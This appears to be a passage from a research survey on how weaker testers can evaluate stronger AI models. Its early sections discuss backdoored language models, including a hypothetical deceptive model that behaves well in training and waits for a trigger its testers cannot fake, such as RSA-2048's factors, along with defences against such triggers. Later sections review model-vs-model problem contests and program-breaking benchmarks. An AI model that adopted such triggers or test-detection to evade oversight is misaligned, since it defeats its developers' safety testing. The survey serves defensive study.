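Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to print a fixed sentence when its input, a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, satisfied a secret rule. In the easy version, the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggers (sequences that satisfied the rule) in the training data, the attacked models told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with as many labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both the attacked models and the defender then scored 50% or 51% on new sequences, no better than chance. The attacked models had memorised much of their training data, with 82% to 87% accuracy on it, without learning the rule.

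The defender in this argument starts with labelled triggers, and obtaining them may be the tester's main difficulty, as Kaneko acknowledges. A tester may also know a rule without being able to satisfy it. The rule for a SHA-1 collision was well known in 2016, but knowing it did not help anyone produce one. A tester that knows a rule can still build a filter that blocks any input matching it.

Still, the result makes the hash-collision fault less likely to arise from poisoned examples, since an attacker would need collisions to put in the training data. But Kaneko points out that Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Hubinger was concerned about a model with aims of its own, which behaves well during training and looks for a condition that its testers can't fake. Such a model could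 choose the factors of RSA-2048 as its signal without having seen them. Kaneko's proof doesn't rule this out, because the rule would come from the model's reasoning and not from labels.

### Changing what the target sees

When a tester can't make realistic synthetic inputs, a developer can try to change the real ones to resemble them. For example, a filter that rewords every message before the target reads it would destroy a hash collision, because changing even one letter of a message completely changes its digest. The tester then doesn't need to be able to find collisions. The filter also removes some of the clues the target could use to tell that it is being tested.

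Rewording prevents the target from seeing its exact input, so it can't check a signature, compare two files or debug a program in which one character matters. Rewording also doesn't remove triggers that lie in the meaning of a text. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a proof after a competent paraphrase, and a filter that removed it would have to block correct mathematics that the tester could not have written. If the generator itself rewrites every input, the target receives only what the generator can express. This makes test inputs and real ones hard to tell apart, but with a weak generator it would remove much of the benefit of having a stronger model. Hubinger considered using a model only on inputs to which the model itself would assign a high probability of appearing in training, which limits its usefulness in a similar way.

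Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a numerical version. The user adds random noise to an input, runs the model on several noisy copies and averages the results. This neutralises any trigger whose change to the input is much smaller than the noise. Even a very weak user can do this, because the number of runs is fixed and the user doesn't need to know the key. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and the user has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are. A dishonest trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

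### Describing an input without building it

The tester can also fake a collision, which avoids the need to find two messages that really share a digest. Programmers routinely do this to see how a program handles a collision, replacing the hash function with one that returns the same digest for every input. The same method works on an AI agent that uses an outside tool to compute digests, since the tester can falsify the tool's output. This takes almost no effort, no matter how much weaker the tester is than the target. It fails if the target computes the digests itself, or tries the tool on a message whose digest it already knows.

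A tester could also ask the target to suppose that two messages collide. The reply would show how the target responds to a case it knows is imaginary. If the target behaves well whenever it suspects a test, that is poor evidence of how it would respond to a real collision. A tester with access to the weights might instead alter the internal state that represents having seen a collision, but would first have to find that state.

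Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger formalised, drops the input altogether. The generator writes a description, α, that an input may or may not fit, such as "contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then makes two estimates about an input x from real use, and training penalises the target by their product:

penalty = P(x fits α) × P(target behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

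The generator looks for the description that makes the penalty largest. Suppose the overseer thinks one input in ten million will contain the factors, and that the target would behave unacceptably on half of those. Without anyone having to factor anything, this gives a penalty of 5 × 10^-8, or about five disasters in 100 million uses.

The overseer's job is much harder than the generator's. It has to estimate how often a type of input that nobody can yet produce will occur in use, and how the target would behave on it. Since the overseer can't run the target on such inputs, it has to base the second estimate on the target's internals. In Hubinger's scheme, both generator and overseer are an "amplified" version of the target, for instance a person who can consult copies of it. Hubinger concluded that the overseer needs to know more about the target than the target knows about itself, which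 makes it close to the opposite of a weak tester.

### The burden on interpretability

The standing objection to relaxed adversarial training is that it only moves the difficulty into interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. The generator can always offer the description "an input on which the target behaves unacceptably", which is accurate but leaves all the work to the overseer. Hubinger accepted this objection and wrote that the approach has little chance of working without adequate methods for reading a model's internals.

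Moving the difficulty may still be worthwhile. Suppose a model contains the equivalent of a line of code that reads "if somebody supplies a solution to this formula, kill all humans". *low vs high stakes alignment*, an undated set of research notes, points out that an overseer can object to that line without being able to solve the formula. The notes add that even this easier game may be unwinnable. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives a more general reason for looking inside a model, which is that developers need AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options but can't safely test for that directly.

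Christiano has also argued that deliberate harm should be easier to find inside a model than ordinary mistakes are. Doing harm competently takes intelligence, and training develops only the parts of a model that do something during training. The parts that would cause a disaster should therefore be active on ordinary training data, where an overseer can watch them. But he warned that if developers repeatedly train away the faults they can see, they may end up with a model whose remaining faults are the ones they can't understand.

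There are theoretical limits to what an overseer can learn from a model's internals. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen trigger and the same on almost all other inputs. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which should be easier than producing it in advance. An efficient defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. But no efficient defender can win for all programs of feasible size, assuming that attackers can use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. For decision trees of moderate size, though, defending is strictly easier than learning.

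How readable trained language models are has to be tested by experiment, because they are not deliberately scrambled programs. In Kaneko's experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender had the attacked model's weights but no triggers, and used an existing method to work backwards from the bad response to strings likely to cause it. The defender then tried inputs based on these strings and labeled them using the model's own responses.

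For triggers of one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples to learn the rule than a defender with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many as that defender. At nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule within 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did. So a tester can sometimes recover a hidden trigger from the weights alone, though this one had two large advantages. It knew the exact sentence the model would print when it misbehaved, and it trained a copy of the base model the attacker had started from, so it was not weaker than the attacker.

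## Contests in which models write problems for each other

Planted instances and hidden triggers both rely on cryptography, and few other subjects have problems that are so much easier to write than to solve. A model that has to write a hard question about geometry or a piece of Python code usually has no theorem to show that the question is hard. It has to think of something difficult itself, which might seem to take as much ability as finding the answer.

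Several research groups have tested that expectation by having language models write problems for each other and scoring each model as both writer and solver. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1535, when the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's set. Tartaglia solved every problem he was given, and Fior solved none.

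The tests in these contests are undisguised and the target's task is to pass them, so evaluation awareness hardly matters. The models that write the problems have at most black-box access to the targets. The contests differ mainly in who checks the answers.

### Puzzles that come with a solution

In The Token Games, the contest run by Henniger and Poesia, 18 models played 918 duels of 14 turns each. In each turn, one model, the generator, writes a puzzle for the other to solve, and then they swap roles. Each puzzle is a Python function that returns "true" for a correct input. A computer first tests the generator's own solution. If it fails, the opponent scores a point. If it works, the opponent sees the function without the solution, and the generator scores only if the opponent can't find a working input. The generator can see the duel's earlier puzzles and their results.

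Each model wrote 714 puzzles, 42 for each opponent. Of the 12,852 puzzles in total, 28.2% came with a wrong solution, opponents solved 55.6%, and about 16% had a correct solution that the opponent failed to find. The models' success rate as puzzle writers rose during a duel, from 12.7% on the first turn to an average of about 17% over the last seven.

Good solvers tended to be good generators, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 means the two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier tournament with ten models. The models' ratings as generators also correlate with their scores on five outside benchmarks, at between 0.69 and 0.84, so the link is not just an effect of measuring ability in the duels themselves.

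Results for eight of the contestants show that generators failed in two ways. The last column is the rate of supplying a working solution multiplied by the rate of then beating the opponent.

| Model | Valid puzzles it solved | Its puzzles with a wrong solution | Its valid puzzles that beat the opponent | Turns it won as generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
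| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 28.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 51.8% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved similar shares of the puzzles they faced. Haiku's solutions to its own puzzles nearly always worked, but the puzzles were so easy that it won only 13 of its 714 turns as generator. Gemini 3 Flash got more than half of its own solutions wrong, but its opponent failed to solve about a quarter of its valid puzzles. Two models of roughly equal solving ability can therefore differ more than sixfold in how many hard tests they produce, depending on how hard they try to make their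 puzzles.

Comparing GPT-5.5 at high and low effort isolates the effect of thinking time. At low effort, the model produced about an eighth as many tokens per call, and most of the drop in its success rate as generator came from wrong solutions. If it had supplied working solutions as often as it did at high effort, and its valid puzzles had been no harder than they were, it would have won about 26% of its turns.

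The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7, which also entered twice. Its low-effort version produced about 40% as many tokens per call as the other version and won 12.3% of its turns as generator, while the other version won 16.9%.

### Cryptography without a calculator

Cryptographic puzzles were among the hardest in the contest, as expected from the theory of one-way functions. GPT-5.4 beat xAI's Grok 4.20 with six lines of code that amount to a factoring problem whose answer is the prime 2^127 − 1. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 puzzles about elliptic curves, a subject no other model used.

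In principle, a very weak model could also win this way. It could pick a random string of 30 characters, compute its SHA-256 digest and ask for an input with that digest. A short program can create this puzzle almost instantly, and none of the contestants could solve it. But the models had to work out their solutions without running any code.

This was difficult even for strong models. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a miniature RSA puzzle that asks for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. It gave 123,456 as the solution but had got the arithmetic wrong, so it lost the turn. GPT-5.5 used a sound elliptic-curve construction but lost its turn because it misremembered one digit of a 64-digit constant.

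Weak generators therefore did poorly in this contest partly because of its rules. With a Python interpreter, almost any model that knew the trick could have won nearly every turn, but, as with factoring, those wins would have revealed little about the opponents.

### Weaker generators against stronger targets

Henniger and Poesia's tables give totals for each model rather than each pair, but the totals are enough to show how weaker models did against the strongest one. GPT-5.4 solved the largest share of valid puzzles, so by that measure all 17 of its opponents were weaker. In 714 turns they gave it 455 valid puzzles, and it failed to solve five, so their combined success rate was 0.7% per turn.

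A second set of results gives higher rates. After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to the same three models. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 81%, Qwen3.8 27B 77%, and Grok 4 Fast 57%. Grok's capability gaps, calculated from these solve rates, are about −1.2 logits against Nano and −0.9 against Qwen. Grok had also competed in the duels, so its puzzles show how a weaker generator does against two stronger targets. Nano failed 29 of the 506 Grok puzzles it attempted (5.7%), and Qwen failed 50 of 503 (9.9%). Grok had written these puzzles for other opponents, so it could not tailor them to either model.

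Even at rates like these, a cheap generator may find more failures per dollar than an expensive one that beats the target more often. Grok 4 Fast cost $1.67 to run for the whole tournament, including solving, and won 43 turns as generator, or about 4 cents per failure found. GPT-5.4 cost $400.63 and won 431 turns, or about 93 cents per failure. This comparison may overstate Grok 4 Fast's advantage, because many of its wins may have come against the weakest solvers, such as GPT-4o.

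A model can also write puzzles that it can't solve itself. Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles to solve without the notes it had made when writing them, and the models solved about 90%. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 74 of its 327 puzzles, but its opponents in the duels had solved 50 of those 74. Working backwards had therefore let DeepSeek write puzzles that it couldn't solve but its opponents usually could. GPT-5.4 failed 115 of its 670 puzzles, and its opponents had solved only 16 of those.

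When failures are this rare, it matters what the checker counts as a failure. In one duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a short expression that evaluates to its own text. Claude Opus 4.8, which solved a slightly larger share of valid puzzles over the tournament, found the intended answer but put it in the backticks used to format code. The checker ran the answer with the backticks included, so Gemini won the turn. Claude did fail to follow instructions, but a tester interested in reasoning would want to discard the result. A few cases like this could explain all five of GPT-5.4's losses.

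### Problems with a separate checker

In MathDuels, 19 models, some of them the same system at two levels of effort, each wrote 30 problems spread evenly over six areas of mathematics. Every model then tried to solve all the problems it had not written. A problem is still usable if the model that wrote it got the answer wrong. The models did not see how any particular opponent had done when they wrote their problems, so they could not adapt to it.

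Each problem went through three stages:

1. The model writes a prompt that asks for a hard problem in a given area.
2. It follows its own prompt and produces a problem whose answer is a single mathematical expression.
3. It rewrites the problem to require deeper reasoning.

A program compares the solvers' answers with the generator's. If any differ, a separate verifier, GPT-5.4 at high effort, checks whether the problem has a unique, well-defined answer and picks the correct one from the candidates. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems. For the other disputed problems, its choice replaced the generator's answer.

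Xu and colleagues then rated models and problems together with the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests:

P(model m solves problem p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_m − d_p))

Here s_m is the model's ability and d_p is the problem's difficulty, both on the logit scale. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and about an 88% chance of solving one that is two units easier. The abilities and difficulties are fitted jointly to all 10,062 attempts, with a small penalty that keeps the difficulty estimates finite for problems that every model or no model solved. Solving a hard problem then counts for more than solving an easy one.

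A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems, converted to Elo points. If the model got its own problem wrong, its credit for that problem is capped at the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly. Without this cap, a model could get a high rating by writing problems it did not understand.

Better solvers again tended to be better authors, but the correlation was weaker. The rank correlation between solver and author ratings, calculated from the full leaderboard, is about 0.6. Grok 4.20 is the 7th best solver but ranks last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort has the lowest solver rating, 236 points below the next model, but ranks 8th of 19 as an author. Since every other contestant is a better solver, each failure on one of its problems is a stronger model failing a problem written by a weaker one.

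Grok 4.20 has a low rating because it wrote routine exercises. One could be solved in two short steps with a standard formula, and every model got it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best author, asked how many groups (a basic kind of algebraic structure) with 2,024 elements satisfy a certain condition, and only eight models found the answer, which is 15. Problems could be hard without looking advanced. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of technical concepts that 17 models solved, but only 11 solved its problem about counting the ways to colour the corners of a 12-sided figure under a few simple rules.

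Strong generators had a clear advantage against strong targets. Xu and colleagues took the three best solvers, excluding the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted the problems that at least one of the three failed to solve. These made up 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17. The 27.6% figure covers 275 problems, but two models writing 30 each would produce only 60, so the comparison presumably includes problems from outside the main run.

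The 8.0% figure is better evidence about weak generators than the 27.6% figure. It comes from 17 models, of which 14 have lower solver ratings than all three targets and the other three are the targets themselves. About one in twelve of the problems from this mostly weaker group made at least one target fail. The rate against any single target must be lower.

Much of the problems' difficulty came from the three-stage procedure. Xu and colleagues had the four models that were best at writing problems use one, two or all three stages, and counted the wrong answers in 432 attempts at each set. The error rate was 5.1% when the model wrote the problem directly, 9.5% when it first wrote its own prompt, and 25.0% when it also rewrote the problem to be harder. The capability gap stayed the same throughout, so better instructions alone raised the error rate about fivefold. The experiment does not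 show whether a weak model would gain as much.

Letting the solvers run code reduced the last figure only to 21.1%, and letting the generators run code did not raise it. Here the verifier could correct the generators' arithmetic, so running code was less useful to the generators than it would have been in The Token Games.

### Does separate checking help weak generators?

A model should need less ability to write a test if someone else can correct its answer, because it only has to pose a good problem. DeepSeek V3.2 provides an example in each contest. In MathDuels, it wrote a sound problem about the norm of an operator, which measures how much the operator can stretch a function, but gave the wrong answer. Fifteen of seventeen solvers found the correct value, 1/π, and the verifier adopted it. The problem stayed in the contest as a valid test, which the other two solvers failed.

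DeepSeek's miniature RSA puzzle in The Token Games was also valid. It has exactly one solution below 1,022,117, because 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013 and neither 1,008 nor 1,012 is divisible by 5. The rules still gave the point to the opponent, without requiring it to attempt the puzzle.

A third contest falls between these two. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models question each other over 3,600 rounds in subjects ranging from mathematics to linguistics. The generator supplies a question, an answer and a way to verify it. Three models that do not compete must all accept these before the target sees the question, and the generator loses a point if any of them rejects them. The checkers are therefore separate, but the generator still loses the round if its answer is wrong. The models' rankings as generator and as target had a correlation of 0.76.

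Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the questions it received but ranked last at writing them, because the judges rejected 30.0% of those it wrote. Many rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the stated answer. In some cases, the model found a flaw while verifying the question and corrected its reasoning, but left the question unchanged.

If better solvers write better problems because they must supply a correct answer, the correlation between solving and writing should fall when invalid problems are excluded and writers are scored only on how often the target fails their valid ones. It falls in both of the stricter contests, according to calculations from their published tables.

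| Contest | Models | Checker | If the generator's answer is wrong | Correlation, all problems | Correlation, valid problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | 18 | Python | It loses a point | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| LivingArena | 10 | Three outside models | It loses a point | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| MathDuels | 19 | GPT-5.4 | The problem stays, with capped credit | – | 0.60 |

This supports the hypothesis, though not strongly. The correlations are imprecise because so few models were compared. The rough 95% interval is 0.55 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.81 in The Token Games, and 0.2 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.60 in MathDuels, so chance alone could explain the difference. Removing invalid problems also doesn't fully imitate separate checking, because it excludes problems like DeepSeek's RSA puzzle, where only the supplied answer was wrong.

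Low reasoning effort may hurt a model's solving more than its problem writing, but the results are mixed. Four models entered MathDuels at both high and low effort, and three of them dropped more places as solvers than as authors at low effort. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 8th to last in solving but only from 4th to 8th in writing. In The Token Games, low effort moved GPT-5.5 from 2nd to 5th in solving and from 2nd to 12th in writing, mostly because of wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell further in solving than in writing.

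Several other differences between the contests could explain the results:

- **Subject matter.** When Chen and colleagues restricted LivingArena to one subject at a time, the share of questions that beat the target ranged from 1.4% in the humanities and social sciences to 12.4% in quantitative reasoning. The judges rejected 14.4% of questions in the first group and 39.6% in logic.
- **Sample size.** An author rating in MathDuels rests on at most 30 problems, compared with 714 turns in The Token Games. Six models have author ratings within 96 points of each other around Gemini 3 Flash's 8th place, so that rank could easily change.
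- **Scoring.** MathDuels averages the difficulty of a model's problems, while the other two contests count wins. The cap on credit also works against models that often get their own answers wrong, so it may hide some of the advantage that separate checking gives them.
- **Feedback.** Generators in The Token Games and LivingArena see how their earlier problems fared, and a stronger model may make better use of that information.
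- **Prompting.** The three stages in MathDuels give every generator extra time and a plan, which might help a model at low effort most.

Such details can matter a lot. Grok 4.20, for example, ranks last of 19 models at writing problems in MathDuels but 7th of 18 in The Token Games, ahead of five models that solved more of the puzzles they faced.

Older contests also found that models that are better at solving problems can be worse at setting hard ones. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models set and grade mathematics and programming problems for each other. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the better solvers in programming but set some of the easiest problems. The models graded each other's work using the setter's answer as a guide. Human annotators found no unsolvable problems, but each model set only five problems per subject. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*,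 Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) report that weaker models can distinguish between stronger ones by setting challenges that a computer can verify.

### How good the checker has to be

A separate verifier takes on part of the work and may need more ability than the model that wrote the problem. In MathDuels, the verifier, GPT-5.4, is also the best solver in the contest. A developer testing the strongest model has no equally strong and independent model to settle disputes. The verifier also picks from answers the models submitted, so it can't establish the correct answer to a problem that none of them solved.

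Using a contestant as the verifier might also favour that contestant's own answers. To test this, Xu and colleagues verified 414 problems again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases, and on the right answer to 99.4% of the remaining problems. They disagreed on the answers to two problems, and a check by hand showed that each verifier had been wrong about one of them. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both verifiers made.

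LivingArena used three judges that were probably weaker than its best contestants. One of them, GLM-5.2, solved 80.8% of the valid puzzles it faced in The Token Games, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.5. The judges saw the generator's answer and verification procedure, which made their task easier than solving the question. But Chen and colleagues have not had experts systematically audit the panel's decisions. GPT-5.5 answered 98.6% of the questions that the panel admitted, so nine weaker generators found only about four failures in 360 rounds. If the panel accepted a few wrong reference answers, those failures might not be real errors by GPT-5.5.

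One result suggests that most of the failures in LivingArena were real. Chen and colleagues used half the games to find subjects in which a model had failed a question, and the other half to check whether it failed in those subjects again. On questions written by a different generator, models failed 18.3% of the time in subjects where they had already failed, compared with 3.6% elsewhere. Isolated mistakes by the judges would not produce this pattern, but judges who were unreliable in particular subjects could produce some of it.

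Python puzzles need no such panel, because a computer can check any proposed input. A contest could keep a puzzle even if its supplied solution fails, and count it as valid if any model later finds an input that works. The Token Games discarded 3,621 puzzles because of a wrong solution, most of them written by models that were weaker at solving. Some of these puzzles had no solution, but nobody has counted how many were hard tests.

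## Finding the input that breaks a program

A model that writes a whole puzzle has to invent a problem and know its answer. Finding an input that makes an existing program fail requires less of the model, because a correct program can supply the answer.

Programming competitions produce many faulty programs to practise on. Competitors write a program that must give the correct output for every allowed input, within limits on time and memory, and an online judge runs it on hidden tests. On some sites, including Codeforces and China's Universal Online Judge (UOJ), users can "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs that make them fail.

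These experiments test a finished program, not the person or model that wrote it. The program doesn't change, it can't detect that it is being tested, and the test generator can usually read all of its code. The capability gap is therefore between the generator and the program's author.

### A fault that fourteen bytes expose

One problem from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) gives rules such as "the smallest number between positions 2 and 5 is 3" and asks for a list of numbers that satisfies all of them. If no such list exists, the program should print −1.

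One program passed every official test for this problem despite containing a fault. It keeps the required minimum for each position in a table that initially contains only zeros. Later it skips every position whose entry is zero, as if no rule applied there. But zero is also a legal minimum, as in this input:

```
1
1 1
1 1 1 0
```

This input has a single case with one number and one rule, which requires the smallest number from position 1 to position 1 to be 0. The list containing just 0 satisfies the rule, but the program prints −1. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model ARBITER found this input by reading the code and running a few experiments.

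Confirming the failure takes no judgement. A small program called a validator checks that the input obeys the problem's rules. The computer then runs the faulty program and a correct one on the input and compares their outputs.

Somebody still has to write the validator and the correct solution, and a bad validator lets invalid tests through. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that only 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests, a public collection, followed the rules of their own problems. The CodeHacker system therefore first tests its own validator with illegal inputs that the validator might accept and unusual legal ones that it might reject, and repairs it after each mistake. Human experts were needed in fewer than 5% of cases, such as those where checking an input means proving that a network has a route through every point.

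A weak generator in this setting therefore benefits from the ability of whoever wrote the correct solution. It loses this advantage if nobody can solve the problem.

### Breaking programs compared with solving problems

Early results suggested that models were much worse at breaking programs than at writing them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs by 304 programmers from recent Codeforces contests. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, broke 8.6% of them, but could solve an estimated 48.7% of the same problems, based on its competition rating. Seeing a correct solution raised o3-mini's success rate only to 9.3% and lowered DeepSeek R1's from 5.8% to 4.6%.

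These rates are low partly because the benchmark leaves out the easier cases. Sinha and colleagues preferred programs that had passed many tests before failing, especially those that had passed every test until another competitor broke them. They then had a model write a random input generator for each problem without seeing the faulty program, and ran it for up to a minute. This broke 58 of the 403 programs, which they removed, so o3-mini's score doesn't include them.

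They also removed 21 programs whose authors had deliberately inserted code that gives a wrong output when the input contains one unlikely constant, perhaps to exploit the points that Codeforces awards for hacks. These planted triggers don't use cryptography, so anyone who reads the code can see the constant, though random inputs would almost never contain it.

A correct solution helped much more when a model could run it than when it could only read it. DeepSeek V3's rating implied it could solve only 10.8% of the problems. It broke 2.4% of the programs on its own and 3.7% after reading a correct solution. When it instead wrote a search that tried random inputs and compared the faulty program with the correct one, it broke 15.1%. That is more than o3-mini broke in any condition it was tested in, but o3-mini was not tested in this one. When the models had no correct solution, they had to write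 their own slow but simple one for the comparison. On average, about 30% of their searches ended in a false alarm because that solution was wrong.

REFUTE's main result no longer holds for the best models. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a larger benchmark built from programs submitted to UOJ. Its easy group contains 479 programs that failed the standard tests. Its hard group contains 1,046 programs that passed those tests, but another user later found an input that broke them. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

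| Model | Problems solved | Easy group broken | Hard group broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 51.8% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

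Every model had a higher success rate at breaking programs than at solving problems, the reverse of REFUTE's result. The problems here are harder, and some are as hard as the last problem of an International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Whether breaking looks easier than solving therefore depends on the problems and programs that researchers choose. Better solvers were still better at breaking programs, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the first and last columns.

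In October 2026, Deng and colleagues tested newer models on the same programs. GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of the hard group and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. The models' task was also harder, because they had to decide whether each program was faulty. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same in both studies, which suggests that the results are comparable. On the programs in REFUTE that had passed every initial test, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had succeeded only about 4% of the time.

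Most of Claude's misses came from not suspecting a fault. It judged about a quarter of the hard group to be correct. When it submitted a valid input, the program failed 90% of the time.

### Why generators write programs

In REFUTE and UOJ-Bench, the model writes a short program that prints the input instead of writing out the input itself. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters in *HARDTESTGEN*, using a problem about trees, which are networks that branch out from a single root. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root.

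A naive solution walks from each node to the root and adds up the lengths on the way. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical node is about 12 steps from the root, so the program takes roughly 1.2 million steps. A random tree will practically never be a single chain, but in a chain the average walk is 50,000 steps and the total is about 5 billion, which is too slow.

A model writing this test out by hand would have to produce about 100,000 lines without a mistake. A program can generate it with a loop that attaches each node to the one before it. The loop for a random tree is nearly the same but attaches each node to a random earlier one. The chain is therefore no harder to generate than the random tree, but the tester has to think of it.

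He and colleagues had GPT-4o make tests in four ways, at an average cost of 23 cents per problem:

- It writes out ten small inputs.
- It writes a program that draws random inputs within the allowed limits.
- If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", it instead writes a separate generator for each, because random inputs might nearly always give the same answer.
- It imagines several wrong or slow solutions, then writes programs that produce inputs to defeat them.

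GPT-4o was given a correct solution but not the programs it was testing. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The next table shows how many of the programs that passed the tests were correct.

| Author of the programs | Written-out inputs only | With random generators added | With all types of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
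| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Human programmers | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

The rows start from different shares of correct programs, so only the changes within a row are informative. Random generators helped no matter who wrote the programs. Tests aimed at imagined mistakes added 14.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs but only about two on GPT-4o's and on people's. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write programs that are correct but slow. The models' wrong programs ran out of time in 30.0% of cases, compared with 14.9% for the human ones.

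### Tests aimed at one program

Reading the faulty program did not always help the models of 2025 test it, though it should help a tester. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, a benchmark with 500 problems and 100,000 wrong programs. In one task, the tester sees only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs meant to catch wrong programs in general. In the other, it sees one faulty program and gets a single input to break it.

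Two expert programmers, who worked on 20 of the problems, exposed 56.2% of faults with one general input and 93.3% with one aimed at the program. The best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 50.8% with a general input and 43.8% with an aimed one. The two tasks use different samples of programs, which may explain the small drop, but the model clearly gained far less from the code than the experts did. With 20 general inputs, the model exposed 95.7%.

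Size mattered little among these models. Qwen3-8B broke 41.3% of the programs with an aimed input, compared with 36.5% for GPT-4.1, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better than the 72-billion-parameter version.

Untargeted tests find fewer new faults once they have caught the easy ones. CodeHacker attacks programs that passed an existing set of tests but failed the official ones. It runs each program on small inputs to check its guesses about the fault, then writes a generator for the full-sized input. It also tries large and extreme inputs that don't target a particular fault. With GPT-5 mini, the full system broke 51.4% of the programs, compared with 50.1% without the untargeted inputs.

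Reasoning made a much larger difference. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs when it could reason before answering and 23.8% when it could not. When Shi and colleagues added CodeHacker's inputs to the best existing test collection, the share of wrong programs it caught rose from about 85% to 96%.

### Small testers against stronger coders

The most direct evidence on weak generators comes from small models trained to find faults. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to break programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The tester had to supply both an input and the correct output, so it did part of the checker's work.

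| Tester | Correct expected output | Correct output, and the program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 68.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Before training, both small models were worse than GPT-4o-mini at finding inputs that broke GPT-4o-mini's programs. After training, they broke about twice as many of those programs as GPT-4o-mini did. Much of the improvement came from predicting outputs more accurately.

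ATGen also makes the practice programs harder as the tester improves. When the 7B tester breaks a program, the system samples more solutions from GPT-4o-mini until it finds one that is wrong but passes the tester's latest test. The tester then practises on that program. This raised the 7B model's success rate only from 34.0% to 37.0%, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement.

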